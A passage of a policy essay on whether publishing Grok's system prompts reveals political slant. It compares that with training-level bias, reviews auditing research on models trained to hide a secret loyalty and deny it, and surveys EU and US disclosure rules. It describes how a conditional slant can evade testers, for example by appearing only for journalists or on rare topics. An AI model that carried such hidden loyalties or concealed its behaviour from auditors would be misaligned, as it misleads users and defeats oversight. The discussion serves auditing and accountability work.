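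Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behaviour in two ways, either with conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. All 56 models received a system prompt that gave a fictional name and developer but didn't mention the behaviour, so someone could have read an accurate copy of the prompt without learning about it.

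An AI agent then questioned each model, 16 times for every set of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but it helped much less with models trained on demonstrations. Unlike in the earlier contest, tools for examining a model's internal activity did worse than the best chat-based ones.

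The agent knew that each model had a hidden behaviour and could be wrong nine times without penalty, whereas a real auditor examining Grok wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably find more.

Lamerton and Roger studied a narrower case that is closer to the worry about Grok. They trained models of three sizes to favour one politician only under particular conditions. The favouritism appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met those conditions and almost never in others. The researchers then tried five ways of exposing it, making 30 attempts with each on every model. All 150 attempts per model failed, even when the auditor knew the conditions but not the politician. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model.

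Auditors checking Grok for a secret loyalty have an advantage, because the person it would most plausibly serve is obvious. They would still have to guess when it applied.

Access to the training data helped more. Lamerton and Roger gave another model samples of 100 training conversations, some planted to teach the favouritism, and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When planted conversations made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. In the set with the smallest share of planted conversations, one of the three with the worst rating was planted. However, other researchers have shown that training data can pass such checks and still change a model's behaviour.

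### Two models with the same prompt

Imagine two chatbots called Plain and Loyal. They run on the same neutral prompt, which the company has published accurately and in full. The company trained Loyal, but not Plain, to favour its owner. In the earlier notation, *s* is the same for both and only *w* differs.

A tester can check for loyalty to the owner by inventing a report about a factory accident, naming the owner's company in one copy and a rival in the other, and asking each chatbot who was to blame. Plain should give roughly the same answer to both copies, while Loyal should find more excuses for the owner. Asking each chatbot whether it is loyal would probably not help, since Loyal may have learned to deny it. Asking whether the owner is honest is better, but a favourable answer could reflect the facts, a problem the tester avoids by inventing them.

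Loyal could be harder to catch if it helped the owner without mentioning him. An owner who makes electric cars and launches satellites would benefit from slanted answers about fuel taxes or the regulation of space. Swapping names would not reveal the slant, and Plain might give similar answers for ordinary reasons. The tester could ask about many industries and check whether the chatbot's principles, such as its view of subsidies, changed whenever the owner's profits were at stake.

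A rare slant also takes many questions to detect. If Loyal favoured the owner on one topic in 50, a tester who chose topics at random would need about 150 of them for a 95% chance of including an affected one. The tester would also need to repeat each question. If the slant appeared only when the user seemed to be a journalist or a legislator, a tester who asked all 150 questions as an anonymous user would miss it.

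In practice, the public would have Loyal but not Plain, so testers would have to compare Loyal with rival chatbots or an earlier version, which differ in many other ways. They also could not tell Loyal from a third chatbot that learned to admire the owner by accident, perhaps from his fans' posts, because the two could answer every question alike. Only the company's guidelines, training data and rewards could show whether anyone intended the favouritism.

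Defenders of published prompts can reply that an owner in a hurry would edit the prompt, which takes minutes, rather than retrain the model, which is slow and costly. Retraining also involves more people who might object or talk to reporters, as seven current and former employees did to Business Insider. Hasty interference is therefore more likely to come through prompts, and publishing them covers the method for which the 2025 evidence is strongest.

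This reply is less convincing if the owner can wait. xAI already retrains its models for other reasons, and it reported in July 2026 that it was continuously refining Grok 4.5 on new data. Adding a few rules for raters or a batch of examples to training that is already planned would cost far less than starting a new run. xAI also released new versions of Grok in quick succession in 2026, so an owner who missed one release would not have waited long for the next.

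## What else could be disclosed, and what rules require

A company that wanted outsiders to understand its chatbot could disclose much more than the system prompt. Some of this material, such as the guidelines for raters, is as readable as a prompt. Other material, such as a reward model, is useful only to people who can run tests on it. Rules in the European Union and the United States already cover some of this material but mostly direct it to regulators and government buyers.

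### Eight further disclosures

The table sets out what each disclosure could reveal about the Grok episodes. The costs are rough judgements.

| Disclosure | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | Whether xAI intended Grok to consult Musk or distrust the media | Intentions the company leaves out, and whether the model behaves as intended | Low: staff time to write and update it |
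| Log of prompt changes, with times, reasons and approvals | The wording of the May 2025 edit, how long it was live and whether anyone approved it | Edits that bypass the log, text outside the prompt, trained leanings | Very low |
| Injected text and tool descriptions | The retired instructions of July 2025, and the 1,240 extra tokens in Grok 4.7's input | Why the model responds to the text as it does | Low to moderate: the company has to remove users' details |
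| Rater guidelines | What xAI told its tutors about politics, and whether it told them to reward agreement with Musk | Whether tutors followed the guidelines, and how far training amplified their choices | Low, apart from embarrassment |
| Data descriptions | How much of the data came from X, and whether xAI used the "divisive facts" Musk requested | Traits that pass from model to model through harmless-looking text | Moderate: copyright claims and help for competitors |
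| Reward models | Whether training favoured answers that followed Musk | Leanings from other stages of training | High if anyone can download them, lower if outsiders can only query them |
| Continued access to retired versions | Whether the weights explain the differences between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 | Why the weights changed | Moderate: storage and computing time |
| Access for outside auditors | Who asked for the May edit, and whether internal records match the public files | Anything outside the agreed scope, or that nobody wrote down | Moderate to high: fees, staff time and security |

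A fuller log would have answered most of the questions about the February and May edits, and it would be the easiest disclosure to provide. GitHub already records the wording and upload date. xAI could add when the text went live, when it was withdrawn, why it changed and the job title of whoever approved it. Job titles are better than names because users angry about an edit might harass a junior engineer. The log would have shown whether anyone reviewed the February line, which is still unclear. It probably would not have recorded a private request from Musk, since someone hiding the request could enter a bland reason. An auditor who could read internal messages and interview staff would be more likely to find it.

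The log would not have shown the retired instructions of July 2025, but publishing all the injected text would have revealed them. It would also show what the 1,240 extra tokens contain, probably in a page or two.

Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are harder to explain from the prompt's text alone. The easiest place to start is a model specification, which describes how a company intends its model to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan 2026), a policy brief for the nonprofit GovAI, points out that a specification gives a company a baseline for spotting faults. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o after noticing flattery that conflicted with the behaviour it intended. If xAI had already stated that Grok should not adopt its owner's opinions, users could have called the searches a fault on the day Grok 4 came out. xAI announced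 that policy only after users had complained.

A specification can leave out what matters most. Chan notes that an earlier version of Anthropic's specification for Claude had no principles on how independently the model should act. He suggests looking for a company's unstated intentions in its advertising, its tests and its descriptions of training data. For example, a test for sycophancy implies that the company does not want a sycophantic model. By the same reasoning, xAI's test for political bias implied that it wanted Grok to be even-handed, and readers could ask why the company left a similar test out of the list for Grok 4.6.

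Outsiders would need records of post-training to find out whether xAI trained Grok to defer to Musk. The rater guidelines might contain such an instruction. They would also show less obvious choices. Timoneda observes that companies have to decide which political questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and whose views deserve a hearing. But raters also use their own judgment, so neutral guidelines do not guarantee neutral ratings.

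A reward model would allow a more direct test. A researcher could write two answers to a question about immigration that differ only in whether they cite Musk's opinion or another executive's, then score both with the model. In the common method described earlier, a difference of 0.4 in reward is a prediction that about 60% of raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer. If Musk's name raised the score on hundreds of questions, that would be good evidence that training had encouraged deference to him. If it made no difference, the deference might still come from the pre-training data or the example conversations used for fine-tuning.

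Access to old versions of a model would help outsiders check a company's fixes. A researcher could ask the original Grok 4 Willison's question about Israel and Palestine with and without the line that told Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs, to see how well the line worked. Asking a later version the same question without the line would then show whether xAI had also fixed the model itself, as it had promised. Without access to Grok 3, nobody can compare it with Grok 4.3 in the same way. Keeping every version online all year would be expensive, but a company could store the weights and run old versions for researchers for a few weeks each year.

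### Four objections

Protecting trade secrets is a serious objection to disclosing some items on the list. A competitor could use a good reward model to train its own chatbot, and a detailed recipe for mixing training data might save it months of experiments. The objection is much weaker for a log of prompt changes or a rule about how raters should treat political answers. Such rules resemble a newspaper's editorial guidelines, which competitors can read without gaining its reporters or archive. The company can let an auditor inspect the valuable items under a confidentiality agreement. The public then has to trust the auditor, but it learns more than if the company showed the records to nobody.

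Disclosure could also make Grok easier to manipulate. If xAI published a tool description with an instruction to prefer X posts with many likes, campaigners could buy likes before an election. If xAI published its filter rules, people seeking dangerous information could word their requests to get past the filters. xAI could withhold those details and publish the rest, but an instruction about choosing sources can be both politically significant and open to exploitation by campaigners. In that case, xAI could show an auditor the exact rule and give the public a description of it.

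A company can also write documents for show. A specification made of phrases like "truth-seeking", which sounds admirable but rules out very little, would have been consistent with almost everything Grok did in 2025. Outsiders should therefore ask for documents that employees use in their work, with examples. Raters in different places can't score answers consistently from a slogan, so their guidelines have to explain what the company means. This is why the sample answers Business Insider obtained were more informative than xAI's ten principles. A company that expected to publish its guidelines could give the sensitive instructions by word of mouth, but that is hard with a large workforce, and former tutors could describe the instructions to reporters.

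Auditors could answer the last objection, that nobody could read all the records, by sampling them. Timoneda describes a method in which raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for an early assistant, InstructGPT. That makes at least 132,000 answers, which would take 2,200 hours to read at a minute each, or more than a year of full-time work. Current models probably use far more. But if 1% of the records contained an obvious slant, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and software could search the rest. Sampling fails if the slant can't be seen in any single record, as happened when models passed on a preference for a particular animal through lists of numbers.

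Shorter documents can also be hard to check. OpenAI's public specification has more than 30 principles, and Chan counts over 800 possible conflicts between pairs of them. No company could write a rule for every pair, but xAI could explain how Grok should handle the few conflicts that matter most for it, such as when a truthful answer would embarrass its owner.

### Prompts first, or false assurance

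Supporters of publishing prompts first can argue that it takes little work. The text already exists, anyone can read it, and a company can put it online in an afternoon. Waiting until companies also agree to open their training records would leave prompt edits, the quickest way to manipulate a chatbot, hidden for years. A company that publishes its prompts also has to decide who maintains the files and who approves changes, and it could use the same staff and procedures for further disclosures.

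Critics can reply that partial disclosure misleads people. A reader who finds a neutral prompt may conclude that the chatbot is neutral, and the company can cite the file whenever someone alleges a slant. A company can also keep getting credit for openness after its disclosures stop, as happened in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. If only prompts are published, an owner who wants a slanted chatbot might be encouraged to slant it through training instead.

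Published prompts can give false assurance about training, mainly because of what companies and reviewers claim about the files. xAI could reduce this danger with a short notice at the top of the repository, stating which product and model each prompt serves, when it was last in use, what other text the software adds, and that training also affects political answers. Readers would then know what they can't conclude from a neutral prompt. It would make sense to publish the prompts and injected text first and the rater guidelines soon after, since those are also plain text and easy to release. Keeping the prompts secret until everything else is ready would not protect anyone from false assurance, because users would have even less information.

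### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The code came out on 10 July 2025, two days after Grok praised Hitler. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the law on transparency and copyright.

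The provision on prompts is in the chapter that xAI signed. Measure 7.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies to include a model specification in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The specification has to cover four things:

- the principles the model should follow
- how it should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions
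- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt

The report also includes a high-level description of the training method and data. Measure 7.1 does not mention rater guidelines or reward models.

The public does not automatically see any of this. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security laws require them, and must keep the contents confidential under the AI Act. Measure 10.2 provides a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The summary does not have to include the prompt, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information from it. A company may also submit its full report through a public link. Signing the transparency chapter would not have obliged xAI to publish much more, since according to the law firm Freshfields,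 it only encourages companies to consider releasing their model documentation.

Measure 7.1 refers to "the system prompt", although one model can be used with several. Chan argues that a company has to submit the prompts for all of its own products that use the model. His example is Grok 4, whose chat prompt told it to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Its API prompt did not include this instruction, and an official who saw only the chat prompt would not know that developers were using a version without it. Chan's reading is persuasive, but it is one researcher's interpretation and the AI Office could adopt another.

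Samwald and colleagues define a system prompt as material the model receives "before a user interaction begins". That often includes tool descriptions, but it excludes notes attached to search results, which arrive later. The instructions behind the antisemitic posts are a borderline case, because xAI's software apparently added them after someone had tagged the bot. The AI Office could still ask about such text under Measure 10.1, which requires companies to keep a detailed description of how their software components feed into each other.

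The reporting schedule is also slow compared with prompt edits. A company must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. Further post-training can trigger an early update. An edit like the February line about Musk and Trump might not, so it could appear and disappear between two reports. The report's changelog records changes to the report, not every change to the prompt.

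Chan says the submitted prompts have to match the ones in use, and suggests that officials compare them with texts users have extracted. Officials could also ask how the company prevents unauthorized changes. These checks would matter if xAI met the requirement by linking to grok-prompts, because the AI Office would then be relying on files that xAI had not updated for months.

It is unclear how far the chapter covers political slant, if at all. It requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: biological and similar weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The last includes the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations, which could include an owner slanting a chatbot before an election. Companies also have to consider risks to democratic processes and from hateful content when they draw up their own lists of risks.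 Chan treats Grok's instruction to be non-partisan as a possible protection against manipulation. But a company could plausibly argue that a mild lean in answers about taxes is not a systemic risk.

Outside researchers may gain more from Measure 3.5. It commits companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, any reasoning traces, and the versions with the fewest safety measures. Companies must not punish evaluators who follow the rules for publishing their findings, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could use this access to test whether Grok defers to Musk. The measure does not cover training records, and companies can withhold access to a model similar to one already shown to be safe. Companies must keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, but the measure gives evaluators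 no comparable right to use a retired model.

A serious incident triggers a separate report to the AI Office, including an analysis of its cause and the inputs that contributed to it. If this rule had applied to the May 2025 episode, xAI might have had to give officials the text it has never published. However, it is doubtful that the replies would have counted as a serious incident, for example by breaching EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

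The code could not have changed the events of May and July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to demand information or recall models was due to begin a year later. Grok 4 came out before the rules applied, and Grok 4.6 came out after the Commission's powers were due to begin. Enforcement also depends on staff, and the experts who led the drafting of the chapter called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also called for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of information about an edit ordered by an owner.

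### Federal purchases in the United States

The US federal government has used its purchasing power to get similar information. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok 4's release, Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

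The order, as published in the Federal Register, allows companies to meet its openness requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Because these are alternatives, a company might comply by disclosing test results and never show its prompt. The rule also covers only intentional judgments, so xAI would not have broken it if Grok learned to favour Musk by accident.

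The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) separates the documents that agencies must request from those they may request. For every language model they buy, agencies must ask for:

- the policy on acceptable use
- model, system or data cards
- guides for users
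- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

This list does not include the system prompt. Agencies may request it if they decide they need more information for the planned use, particularly its instructions for handling evidence that is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. The lines telling Grok to assume media bias would be an example. Agencies may also ask about training that affects factual accuracy, about filters, and about tests for political bias. Vought suggests testing for bias with pairs of prompts on political topics, the kind of test xAI used for Grok 4.

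The guidance comes closer to covering training records than a rule about prompts alone would, but it does not specifically call for rater guidelines or reward models. It also advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data where practicable. An agency that buys through a reseller may get less, because the original developer has to be willing to cooperate. The documents go to the agency, and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them.

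Agencies should make these requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. But Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance does not prohibit the purchase of any particular model. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the terms to those contracts before extending them, but only where practicable. National security systems are exempt, though the budget office encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

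The Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff a letter about the guidance in May 2026. The budget office's memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director extends it. Until then, a civilian agency considering Grok could ask for the prompt and an explanation of the extra tokens in the API. The guidance gives no such right to members of the public who use the same model.

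### State laws and the White House accord

California has two disclosure laws that bear on companies such as xAI, but neither, as enacted, requires them to publish system prompts. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to post a summary of the datasets they used, including data for fine-tuning. The summary covers matters such as the data's sources and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. It could help outsiders learn whether a model was trained on X posts, but the law does not require developers to disclose the instructions given to raters. Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as mass deaths, which do not include a chatbot's political slant.

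The newest commitments are federal and voluntary. In September 2026, Trump and technology executives signed an accord covering safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding". Six companies, including xAI's owner SpaceX, have since agreed to deadlines. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that they have promised to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their safety controls in place a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

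None of the dated commitments mentions system prompts, rater guidelines or training data. An auditor hired to check "model safety" might examine all three, or might look only at risks such as cyberattacks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells assessments of this kind, so it could profit from stricter rules, but the question is fair when the company under review hires the auditor. An audit of SpaceX would help explain the Grok episodes only if the contract gave the auditor access to the old prompt logs and training records and allowed the auditor to report their contents.
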